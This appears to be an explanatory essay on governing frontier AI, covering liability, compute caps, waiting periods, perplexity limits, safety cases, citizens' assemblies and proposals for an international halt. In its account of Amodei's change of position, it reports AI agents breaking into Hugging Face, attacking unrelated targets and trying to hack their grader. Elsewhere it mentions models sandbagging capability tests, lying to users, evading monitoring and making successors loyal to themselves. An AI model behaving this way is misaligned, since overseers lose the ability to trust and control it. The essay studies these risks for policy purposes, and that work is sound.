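Liability law does not require anyone to approve a model in advance. Someone harmed by a model can sue, and a court decides whether the developer must pay. In a negligence case the court examines whether the developer took reasonable care. Under strict liability the victim does not have to prove carelessness. A new EU directive extends strict liability for defective products to software, including AI, sold from 9 December 2026.

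Liability has an advantage over licensing because it leaves complicated trade-offs to the developer, which knows most about its own model, and gives the developer a financial reason to judge them well. Regulators often know too little to judge these trade-offs, a problem that Amodei associates with the economist Friedrich Hayek.

Liability works much less well for catastrophes than for smaller harms, because no company can pay more than it has. Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing 10 million deaths. At $10 million a life, the harm would be $100 trillion and the expected harm $100 billion. A developer worth $2 trillion could lose at most that amount, so its own expected loss is $2 billion. It would have a financial reason to spend up to $2 billion on preventing the disaster, even though spending up to $100 billion would be worthwhile for society. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil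 has proposed raising the damages in smaller cases that came close to a catastrophe, and requiring developers to buy insurance. Both would help, but courts would have to recognise near misses, and insurers would have to price a risk that has never materialised.

### Choosing which technologies to build

Governments and companies can also steer by deciding what to develop first. In 2002 Bostrom proposed differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangerous ones. Sandbrink and colleagues developed the idea in *Differential Technology Development* (2022), which distinguishes technologies that make another technology safer, technologies that defend against its misuse, and substitutes that deliver the same benefit with less risk.

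Someone can believe that every possible technology will arrive eventually and still support the approach, because it changes only when each one arrives. If a dangerous capability arrives in year five and the defence against it in year eight, people are exposed for three years. Speeding up the defence by two years cuts the exposure to one year, as would delaying the danger by two years. Someone who thinks AI cannot be slowed can therefore gain some of the same safety by working on defences.

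Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, turned this into a programme called defensive acceleration in his essay *My Techno-Optimism* (2023). He favours technologies that help defenders more than attackers and don't need a central authority to decide who the good people are. Examples include vaccines, air filtration, secure software and tools for checking disputed claims. Anthropic's policy proposal contains similar measures, including screening synthetic DNA orders and stockpiling protective equipment.

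Sorting technologies into attack and defence is difficult when one model can do both. Mythos Preview's ability to find software flaws helps whoever uses it first. Who gets access first therefore matters more than which technology is invented first, and defenders need time to install fixes. Anthropic concedes that society's defences against loss of control and automated research are "less developed" than those against biological and cyber risks. Buterin himself thought defence might not arrive in time. In January 2025 he suggested that governments build the ability to cut the world's available compute by 90 to 99% for a year or two in an emergency.

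Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, would base the rules on the type of AI system. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025) he argues that the danger comes from combining high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence. A program that predicts the shapes of proteins is highly capable but narrow. A self-driving car is autonomous but does one job. A chatbot that answers questions on any subject is general but acts little on its own. Aguirre thinks people can get most of the benefits they want from tools like these, which have only one or two of the three properties. He would put the strictest legal liability on systems that have all three.

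His categories are useful because they identify which steps make a system riskier, but those steps also make it more profitable. A customer who has to approve every action spends time doing so, and a developer can turn a capable chatbot into an agent by connecting it to other software and letting it run in a loop. On the day of the White House Accord, OpenAI presented products designed to be more persistent and independent, including a personal assistant. Tool AI would therefore need rules, and enforcers would have to measure autonomy, which is much harder than counting FLOP.

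Other researchers object to general chatbots because of harms unrelated to catastrophe. *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?* (2026) covers labour conditions, environmental damage and the loss of users' skills, and recommends more non-conversational systems and AI designed as modular infrastructure. Its proposals overlap with Aguirre's. A government could support some of them through research funding and its own purchases without settling how dangerous superintelligence would be.

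### Institutions and resilience

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), think both the AI industry and many of its strongest critics pay too much attention to capability. They call advanced AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor compared AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world only as people reorganised their work around them.

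In medicine, for example, AI may find drug candidates much faster, but clinical trials take years. Kapoor and colleagues want to know whether institutions could speed up trials without making them less safe. Enthusiasts tend to ignore the delay, and sceptics often point it out without asking how to shorten it. Kapoor and colleagues also expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they have less confidence in restricting access to a few groups or in aligning each model. They think the most neglected defence is resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm when some models are misused or go wrong.

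One group of researchers takes seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but thinks most tests focus on tasks whose results are easy to check. In the group's own first tests on open-ended research, expert reviewers "unambiguously rejected" the papers that AI agents produced. The group plans to repeat the tests with newer models.

Their argument is strongest for benefits, which usually need the cooperation of hospitals, courts and employers, whereas harm often needs no cooperation. For example, the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face did not need the company to reorganise first. AI companies also adopt their own models faster than other organisations do, so the slow spread of AI through the economy does little to slow its use in building the next model. Resilience is worth having at any speed of development, but faster progress leaves less time to build it.

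### Who should steer

Every tool described so far gives decisions to companies, officials or the experts they choose. Karpf complains that Amodei's moral concerns and financial interests cannot be aligned. He remarks that Amodei was worried enough to call for slower progress, but not enough to delay Anthropic's sale of shares to the public.

Elected governments are the obvious alternative, but they don't always follow public opinion. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) covers five national polls from 2026 in which between 55% and 77% of American adults said that AI was moving too fast or should slow down. The Trump administration rejected calls for a slowdown. The wording varied between polls, and people who said that AI should slow down may not have considered the drawbacks.

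Hélène Landemore, a political scientist at Yale, and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, propose a citizens' assembly in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026). Members of such assemblies are usually ordinary people, chosen by lot to resemble the population and given time to question experts and deliberate. This one would represent the diversity of humanity and be independent of AI companies and national governments. Landemore and Tang argue that competitors will hold back only if they can trust one another to do the same, which requires inspection and a witness they all believe. Evaluators hired by a company to judge it against its own limits cannot reassure its rivals, let alone a rival government.

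They are right that independence from one's own employer is not enough to win a competitor's trust. An assembly's influence is less certain. Ireland's assembly recommended legalising abortion in 2017, and voters approved the change in a referendum the next year. In France, a convention of 150 citizens proposed climate measures in 2020. President Macron had promised to pass them on "without filter", but the law that followed was much weaker. A Global Assembly of 100 people chosen by lot from around the world discussed climate change in 2021, but no government had to respond. An assembly on AI would start in the same position. It could still help settle how much risk is acceptable for how much benefit, a question on which technical experts have no special authority.

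### Judging models that keep changing

These rules all depend on someone being able to tell whether a model is dangerous. METR's reviews of Anthropic's August risk report are among the best evidence on how well outsiders can do that. The first, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), came out on 20 October. The three reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, without the access that embedded evaluators now have. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or cut parts of it but did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

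Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk of a catastrophe from misalignment in its July models was low. They believed this mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause one, and gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

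Advocates of steering can take encouragement from Anthropic's willingness to let outsiders publish such a critical review, but less from the reviewers' reasons. If a model is safe mainly because it cannot do enough damage, each more capable successor will be less safe unless safeguards and alignment also improve. An evaluator can point this out but cannot provide the missing safeguards or the time to develop them.

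The second review, on AI systems that automate AI research, had much better access, including a private version of the risk report and extensive unpublished data. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators again agreed that the risk from the models of 15 July was low, but also found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. With more access, outsiders could challenge the company on whether its models had reached that threshold.

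METR published that finding on 5 November, sixteen weeks after the date it described. The executive order allows the US government up to 30 days with a model before release, so officials deciding on the July models would have had neither review. More evaluators, working inside the company during training, could shorten the delay. Otherwise the developer would have to wait for them, which would slow it down somewhat.

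## Slowing AI development without stopping it

Having to wait for outside reviewers would slow a developer down as a side effect, but Amodei now wants developers to slow down on purpose. In January 2026 he called even a substantial slowdown untenable, and Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quoted him describing the arrival of powerful AI as a rite of passage, "both turbulent and inevitable". In September he wrote that companies "must slow the pace" at which they improve their models, though he expected progress to still seem fast.

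### Why Amodei changed his position

One of Amodei's reasons was that AI had begun to speed up AI research. He wrote that progress had been "drastically faster" since roughly that summer, mainly because AI models were doing more of the work of building their successors. He said this recursive self-improvement was starting across the industry, including at Anthropic, and could move faster than people's ability to understand and control the results.

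Estimates differ on how much of the acceleration comes from AI. METR estimated that Anthropic's research had sped up over the past year and that AI caused 80% of the speed-up. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts AI's share below half and attributes part of the acceleration to researchers having more chips. Companies have a strong incentive to provide those chips as researchers become more productive, because more productive researchers can test more ideas.

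Amodei's other reason was the July break-in at Hugging Face. In his account, a large group of OpenAI's AI agents behaved like "a fanatically devoted collective". Without being asked to, they attacked targets unrelated to their task. They also sacrificed themselves for the group's success and tried to hack the program grading them. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. OpenAI then paused training for two weeks and added security controls, Kahn (2026) reported in Fortune.

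Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months, a similar group of agents with the same misalignment but greater ability could take over much of the internet's infrastructure and keep control of it, perhaps causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He also rejected the idea that the incident was one company's failure, since milder ones had happened elsewhere, including at Anthropic. The incident is good evidence that a leading company can lose control of its agents during a test. His forecast is much less certain, because it assumes that capabilities will keep growing at the recent rate while alignment and the internet's defences improve little.

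Amodei thinks the 2023 proposals to pause or slow AI "made little sense" at the time. Models could not yet act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to much effect, so studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks researchers can learn far more from today's models, and that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used it to improve alignment.

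This is less of a reversal than it looks, because his 2025 essay allowed for a slowdown if the evidence of danger became compelling enough, and he now believes it has. But dropping the January claim makes it harder for others to cite him as an authority for the view that nobody can affect how fast AI develops.

### Amodei's three steps

Amodei's plan begins with embedded evaluators. A company that promises to slow down needs someone its rivals trust to confirm that it has. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei warns that some of this coordination is legally difficult and would need government support. Competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back a product.

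In the last step, democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as that is possible and compliance can be checked. By November, Amodei was describing this as the United States pursuing coordination with China while keeping its controls on chip exports. The steps need not happen strictly in order.

The last step largely determines how long a slowdown could continue. *How to pace the US frontier*, an August 2026 paper from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, estimates that China would take about a year to catch up if American companies halted development. Chinese developers are currently less than a year behind, but much of their progress comes from training on the outputs of American models and using methods that American companies discovered. On that estimate, the US could gain at most about a year by slowing down alone, whereas an international agreement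 could gain years or even decades.

In November Amodei turned the plan into an outline for American legislation. Three of its five elements are steering tools described above: risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators. The other two concern speed. One is a limit meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which each model builds the next without any human intervention or understanding. The other would pace frontier AI development as a whole.

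Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports much of the legislation but doubts the strategy behind it. Amodei writes that the right choices can make the risks "very small", but Mowshowitz complains that Amodei asserts this without arguing for it, and that Anthropic is still racing towards superintelligence while it tries to set an example on safety. A moderate slowdown may be enough if Amodei is right about the risks, but it would only postpone the danger if making superintelligence safe requires a scientific advance that is many years away.

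### Five ways to set the speed

To see why some measures slow AI more than others, it helps to know what goes into AI research. Researchers, and now AI agents, think of improvements and write the code to test them, and chips run the tests. Tadepalli uses a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which

speed of software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Doubling both labour and chips doubles the speed of research. Doubling labour alone raises it by only about 46% (2^0.55 ≈ 1.46), because the extra ideas have to be tested on the same chips. The exponents are rough, but under any formula of this kind, a rule can slow research by restricting either labour or chips.

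Delaying a training run postpones one model. Researchers can keep looking for better methods in the meantime, and the company can use the chips for something else.

**A waiting period.** A company may finish a new model but must wait before using it to help build the next one. In the meantime its researchers work with older models, so the rule restricts the AI part of the labour. Suppose a new model would double the speed of research and the company has to wait 14 days to use it. In those 14 days its researchers do what they could have done in 7 with the new model, so they lose a week. If the new model would have made them ten times as fast, they lose 12.6 days. In general the loss is

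waiting period × (1 − 1/speed-up)

and it recurs with each new model.

A waiting period therefore slows development only slightly if AI helps little with research, and more if it helps a lot. The AI Futures Project suggests that people who doubt that recursive self-improvement will be rapid might accept the rule because they would expect it to have little effect. The public could also receive a model before the company used it for research, giving outsiders a chance to find its faults. The rule would delay when a misaligned model could sabotage research or train its successor to share its aims. In August the group's best guess was that research models should be at least nine months old.

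**A cap on research compute** limits the share of its computing power that a company may spend on making AI more capable. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) describes an illustrative company that starts by using 66% of its compute to improve capabilities and 19% to serve customers. Under the cap, those shares change to 20% and 51%, and more compute goes to safety research and to programs that screen out misuse. The company can keep earning money from its chips, so the cap costs it less than leaving them idle would. If a government required companies to use all their compute for customers, the cap would become a pause.

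By Greenblatt's formula, cutting the research share from 66% to 15% would slow software progress to about 51% of its original speed, if labour stayed the same. But AI agents also run on chips, and their research work would count towards the cap. If all the labour came from agents and fell in proportion, the speed would drop to about 23%. A percentage cap also lets research compute grow as a company buys more chips. If total compute doubled every year, a company under a 15% cap would regain its original amount of research compute in a little over two years.

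Compute for safety research could come from capability research or from customers. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) compares the two sources in an economic model. When the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75%, taking compute for safety from customers, mostly early on, lowers the chance to 51%. That is within one percentage point of the best rule Gan tested that also cuts capability research. These results suggest that companies could reduce the risk considerably without slowing down. But the model limits how long any capability can be delayed, so it does not test a slowdown lasting many years.

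A **capability limit** bars companies from going beyond a certain level of AI capability until their safeguards meet a matching standard. The limit can apply to all the models they build or only to those they use for research. Either way, someone has to measure capability, and a company might train a model to do badly on the test. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could probably catch this, for example by training the model further on research tasks to bring out hidden abilities.

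Under **approval by safety case**, a developer has to show that the next step would keep the risk acceptably low. The speed of development then depends on the evidence, and a company that could prove its model safe would not have to slow down at all.

### How much delay the measures would buy

Anthropic announced two of these measures on 30 November 2026: a delay of at least six weeks to its next model's pretraining, and an experimental 14-day waiting period after training each model that advances the frontier (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). For legislation, Amodei proposed an initial waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could lengthen substantially.

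Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, responded the next day with estimates of what these steps would achieve. The estimates for waiting periods refer to two milestones. A Superhuman AI Researcher matches the best humans at AI research and so automates it completely. A Top-Expert-Dominating AI can automate nearly all white-collar work. The estimate for the training delay refers more loosely to "dangerous capabilities".

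| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week training delay | 2–3 days (for "dangerous capabilities") | No separate estimate |
| 14-day waiting period | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day waiting period | About 2 months | About 3.5–5 months |

These figures are medians from a simulation with a very wide range of results. The estimate for the longer waiting period is generous, because it assumes that the waiting period begins in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in a model. Amodei's would apply only to models with significantly greater capabilities. The 14-day estimate assumes that Anthropic's rule stays in place throughout the takeoff, the period of rapid progress as AI takes over AI research. Forecasts of when the takeoff will begin vary by much more than these delays. In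 August the AI Futures Project's staff gave median dates from 2027 to 2030 for an earlier milestone, the full automation of software engineering. The comparison between measures is therefore more useful than any single number in the table.

The six-week delay to pretraining sets capabilities back by only two or three days, about a twentieth of its length. Research continues during the delay, so the company builds up a stock of unused improvements, which Lifland (2026) calls a "software overhang" in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*. When training begins, the company can put all of them into the new model. The model arrives late but is better than it would have been in November, so capabilities quickly return almost to where they were heading. Someone could also steal the unused methods during the delay. A waiting period slows the search for improvements,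 which is why 14 days of waiting can achieve more than 42 days without pretraining.

Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial", given how close together the American companies are. This can be true even if Lifland's estimate is correct, because a company may lose its commercial position in six weeks while the arrival of dangerous AI barely changes. Lifland also thinks the model behind his estimate slightly understates the delay. Anthropic had other aims besides slowing progress, and if the extra time leaves its AI model better guarded and better aligned, the delay will have achieved more than a slowdown of two or three days.

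Outsiders cannot easily tell how much Anthropic gave up. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company had finished pretraining one set of models and was going to use its chips for the later stages of their training anyway. Another replied that Amodei had made the promise so publicly that an employee would probably expose it if it were fake.

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that the company paused training and evaluation of its top models in September "at a real competitive cost to OpenAI", according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026).

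Larsen and Dean claim that a cap on research compute would do much more. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion (the burst of progress they expect from recursive self-improvement) by a year. They think even this would not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and would use the year to negotiate something more durable. The estimate comes from the same forecasting group as the figures in the table, and nobody has tried such a cap.

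### OpenAI's proposal to use perplexity

On 30 November Altman and Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise those limits only as safeguards improve. They had in mind a measure from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. His *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) argued for comparing models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text.

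A language model gives a probability to every word fragment that might come next in a passage. Suppose that, at three points, it gave the fragments that followed probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Their product is 1/64. The perplexity is the cube root of 64, which is 4, meaning that the model's predictions were on average as uncertain as a choice among four equally likely fragments. A perfect predictor would score 1. Researchers usually report the natural logarithm of the perplexity, called the loss, which here is ln 4, or about 1.39, and lower is better on both scales.

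OpenAI has privately tracked perplexity since at least 2019. Since GPT-3.5, it has tested models on its own internal code, which it keeps out of their training data. The Rupture Brief reports a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 (a perplexity of about 2.7). When the loss reached about 0.76 (a perplexity of about 2.1), OpenAI's models began solving open problems in mathematics. A small change in perplexity can therefore come with a very large change in what a model can do.

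Pachocki thinks most of a model's intelligence comes from learning to predict, and that other techniques mainly make use of it. Under the proposal, companies would agree on a series of limits, based on loss and other measurements, and would cross each one only after reaching a particular milestone in their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour. A limit on perplexity, which is calculated from loss, would still apply if a better method let a company reach it with less compute, whereas a fixed cap on training compute weakens as methods improve. Tenobrus, a METR employee quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026), preferred perplexity to compute alone for roughly this reason, but doubted that it was exactly the right measure.

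Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss figures and offered to work on shared measures, but objected to relying on this one.

Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, mainly objects that perplexity measures only pretraining. Companies then use reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and the training process rewards its better attempts. This stage can greatly improve a model without changing the loss measured at the end of pretraining. He points out that OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have roughly the same loss but score 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's internal index of capabilities. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores only 137. A limit on loss could therefore have blocked GPT-4.5 while allowing the more capable o3.

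Kaplan also thinks companies could cheat with almost no sacrifice, by changing how they train a model so that its loss looks worse while its abilities stay the same. If a rule restricted only pretraining, companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks may carry a greater risk of misalignment. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), a Chinese news report on his reply, adds that Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, the simulated settings in which models practise. The company has evidence that faulty environments contributed to some recent incidents.

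Each company measures loss on its own private code, so a score of 0.8 at OpenAI can't be compared with a score of 0.8 at Anthropic. A common test would solve this, but companies would have to keep it out of their training data and let someone else run it. The Rupture Brief notes that neither OpenAI essay includes an outside check.

*At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* (Ivanov) suggests that a perplexity limit might slow progress in open-weight models by about half. It compares the perplexity of 19 such models, released between January 2025 and July 2026, with their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests. At the same perplexity, newer models gained 6.9 points a year. The best open models as a group gained 13.3 points a year, so about 52% of the progress would have continued with perplexity held constant, with a margin of error from 35% to 75%.

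If that pattern held for the leading companies, a perplexity limit could at most halve the speed of progress. Halving it would be a considerable slowdown, much larger than Anthropic's six-week delay seems likely to achieve. But Ivanov is unsure that the result applies to those companies, especially once a limit gave them a reason to concentrate on everything except pretraining. Kaplan predicts that they would respond this way, which would make the effect smaller.

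Kaplan would keep loss as one measure, but he also wants companies to track a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. He thinks these measures could work alongside Amodei's waiting period. They reflect the danger more directly than perplexity does, but they are harder to measure and agree on.

### Compute caps or safety cases

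Amodei and the AI Futures Project both want governments to slow AI development, but they disagree about how. Amodei wants a government to be able to block the training, internal use or release of a model that poses an unacceptable risk. Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, agrees that governments should have this power, but would rather they slow every leading company by capping the share of its compute that goes to research. The cap would apply whether or not anyone had shown that a particular model is dangerous.

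In August the AI Futures Project itself thought that a well-run system of safety cases would be better than a cap. Independent assessors would estimate the risk that each company's work posed over the coming period, and the government would set a maximum. Most of the delay from a fixed cap comes early, when models are less capable. Safety cases would slow companies later in the takeoff, when the danger is greater and more capable models could help with safety research. They would also encourage more targeted responses. If a company caught a model trying to make its successor loyal to itself, the company should withdraw that model rather than simply run fewer experiments.

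For illustration, the group assumed that a takeoff at full speed carried a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover, and that careful regulation could reduce this to about 40% without letting China get ahead. It calculated that this would allow each of three leading companies a takeover risk of roughly 1% per month. At that rate, the chance that all three avoid disaster for 17 months is 0.99^51, or about 60%. By comparison, US aviation rules allow at most a one in a billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. Enforcing the limit would also be difficult, because assessors would have to distinguish a monthly risk of 1% from one of 2% or 3% for a kind of disaster that has never happened.

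By December the group favoured caps. In his response to Amodei, Lifland cites a newer article by the group, *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, and writes that disputes over whether to block a model seem impossible to avoid given the current state of risk assessment. The August proposal had already identified several problems with safety-case-based pacing. Companies would press assessors to find their models safe. Assessors might pay too little attention to long-term research, or to the chance that a rival would steal a model. A government that wanted to punish one company could also present the punishment as a judgement about risk, whereas a cap would apply the same percentage to every company.

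The case for caps depends on separating capability research from other research, but many projects contribute to both. For example, a safety team may make models more reliable, which also makes them more useful to the people building the next model. Larsen and Dean would count any work with some benefit to capabilities towards the cap. In August the AI Futures Project instead suggested requiring companies to publish the results and most of the code from work done with the compute they set aside for safety. A company that secretly used this compute to improve capabilities would then use up its own resources and share the benefit with its competitors. But companies might also keep their best methods out of safety experiments to avoid sharing them, which would make the experiments less useful.

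Others would restrict how companies use new models internally. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, favours blocking internal use over moving compute away from research, mostly as part of a system based on risk assessments. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (2026), a reply by elifland and romeo, compares caps on research compute with waiting periods and a fixed ceiling on the capability of models used for research. Elifland and romeo found caps about as good or slightly better, and thought the best policy, leaving politics aside, would combine them. A cap takes effect at once, while a waiting period has more effect later, as models become better researchers. They thought the choice close enough that campaigners should push for whichever was clearly more feasible.

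California state senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, on 8 December, but it has not become law. It would apply to developers that spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research in the previous year and have trained at least one model with more than 10^25 FLOP. From April 2027 it would cap the share of compute they could use for that research. It would also bar them from using a model to automate frontier research for a set time after its weights last changed, though they could still train it further, test it, sell access to it or use it for safety and security. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, who have advised one of the bill's sponsoring organisations, think it could slow AI development meaningfully (*Analyzing SB 27*, 2026).

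## The view that AI development should be halted by international agreement

SB 27 would slow American companies but still let them build more capable models every year. People who want a halt look at much of the same evidence as Amodei and conclude that a delay of months is too short. A training process sets the billions of numbers that produce a model's behaviour, and nobody can directly adjust what the model aims for. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) points out that companies have not solved much easier versions of this problem. Users can still trick models into giving forbidden answers, and models still cheat on tasks and lie to users despite their developers' efforts.

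If nobody knows how to control a system far more capable than people, researchers mainly need time, and that time runs out once such a system exists. Governments can lift a halt that came too early, but nobody can try again after a company builds an uncontrollable superintelligence.

Scher and colleagues, who work at MIRI, argue against waiting until the danger is clearer, because nobody can reliably predict when a model will develop a dangerous ability. Waiting also makes a halt harder to enforce. Once a dangerous model exists, governments must control what people do with it as well as the training of new models, and that requires far more intrusive monitoring than controlling training alone.

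Scher and colleagues think a 10% chance of extinction is enough to justify a halt. In a 2023 survey of researchers at leading AI conferences, 38% put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, at 10% or more if AI came to outperform people at every task. Scher and colleagues do not fully defend their view that alignment is very hard, and someone who thinks it will be solved within a year or two has much less reason to accept the rest of their argument.

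### Grace's case for considering it

In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), Katja Grace, co-founder of the research group AI Impacts, wrote that in her experience, people who feared extinction from AI had spent about fifteen years trying to design a perfectly good superintelligence, but dismissed slowing AI down as too ambitious. Their reason was that it would mean coordinating a lot of people. She thought this was a double standard, since they responded to huge technical obstacles by working harder but to huge political ones by giving up.

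Grace's first guess was a strong "probably" that slowing AI would work, though she did not claim to know, and she wanted people to think hard before ruling it out. She also suspected that people tend to treat a delay that cannot last forever as no delay at all, and a rule that would miss some dangerous projects as worthless.

Her essay also questions whether AI development is an arms race. In an ordinary arms race, each side does better by building weapons whatever the other does. Grace changed the game so that building might destroy everyone. In her example, building costs 1 unit, and a side that builds alone takes 10 units from its rival. But if anyone builds, there is a 50% chance that both sides lose 10. One side's average results are then:

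| | Rival holds back | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 0 | −10 |
| Build | −1 | −6 |

Each side now does best by copying the other. With the same stakes and a chance of disaster *p*, building alone is worth 9 − 20*p*, so it makes sense only if *p* is below 45%. If the rival is also building, then building makes sense until *p* reaches 90%. Grace stresses that her numbers are invented, and extinction would be far worse than a loss of 10. If disaster meant a loss of 100, building alone would stop making sense at a risk of about 8%, while the 90% threshold would not change.

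Across a wide range of risk estimates, two governments could both prefer that nobody build superintelligence and still race to build it because each expects the other to. An agreement could change those expectations, but a government that put the risk at 2% would still want to build.

Grace also pointed out that if America would regulate AI as long as China did too, as some claim, China could obtain a mutual slowdown by proposing one.

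### Letters, a ban bill and a lawsuit

Three months after Grace's essay, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI companies to "immediately pause for at least 6 months" the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. The letter called on governments to "step in and institute a moratorium" if the companies refused. More than 1,000 industry leaders and scientists signed, including Elon Musk, Yoshua Bengio and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, according to *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, a press release from Senator Bernie Sanders's office. No leading company paused, no government imposed a moratorium, and Musk announced his own AI company, xAI, that July.

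In May 2023, hundreds of scientists and executives signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. It included no call to stop AI development, which made it easier to sign.

The superintelligence statement of October 2025, which eventually gathered tens of thousands of signatures, called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists and the public were satisfied. The 2023 letter had instead set a minimum length for the pause. Because the ban applied only to superintelligence, it left open how close companies could come to building it.

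Some heads of AI companies then offered conditional support for slowing down. Sanders's office quotes Musk saying in December 2025 that he would "certainly slow down AI and robotics" if he could. In January 2026 Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, said he would support a pause if he knew that other companies and countries were pausing too. In February, a month after calling a substantial slowdown untenable, Amodei said he was "absolutely in favor of trying" if other countries also slowed down. Such promises require little of them until the conditions are met, but they suggest that several of these leaders would be less of an obstacle to a joint agreement than to a national one.

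The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superhuman AI, surveyed 2,000 American adults in the autumn of 2025. About 64% thought either that developers should not build superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or that they should never build it. Only 5% favoured fast, unregulated development. The polls Hendrix collected in 2026 asked about the speed of AI development, so they are weaker evidence of support for a halt.

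On 23 September 2026 Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a bill to ban superintelligence permanently. It would also pause advanced AI development in the United States until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had set safety rules. Companies would then have to submit their plans before developing an advanced system and get approval before deploying it. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* proposes up to 20 years in prison for individuals who break the ban and a "corporate death penalty" for companies.

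The Casar-Sanders bill defines superintelligence much more broadly than MIRI does. Its definition covers any system that can match or exceed human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that a developer could easily modify to do so. Many people would say that the best models of late 2026 already qualify. The bill would also ban systems with "precursor characteristics", which, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), include the ability to deceive humans, to modify their own functions or to help design weapons of mass destruction. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that the sponsors themselves say AI systems already in use have these traits. Casar has said the bill would not pause all AI, but a court would decide which systems meet the definitions.

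In *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, Cappelletti (2026) reports that employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the bill, but considers it unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress. Daniel Castro, president of a technology think tank, called a ban "a profound mistake" in a statement from ITIF (2026), arguing that more capable AI could speed up medicine and science and lower costs for families. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but wanted a more measured approach.

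On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and other non-profits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, seeking to block further development of the most advanced models. Claims Journal reported that the plaintiffs rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite company leaders' own warnings about AI.

Neither the bill nor the lawsuit could stop a developer in China. According to Roll Call, Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the technology industry, oppose a compulsory American pause without an international agreement. The bill would direct the US government to seek such an agreement but does not set out its terms.

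### The draft agreement

Scher and colleagues have drafted an international agreement to halt AI development, with fifteen articles modelled largely on arms-control treaties. In 2025 they estimated that an American pause would gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up. A deal between the United States and China alone might gain a couple of years before someone else caught up. They therefore want every country to join eventually.

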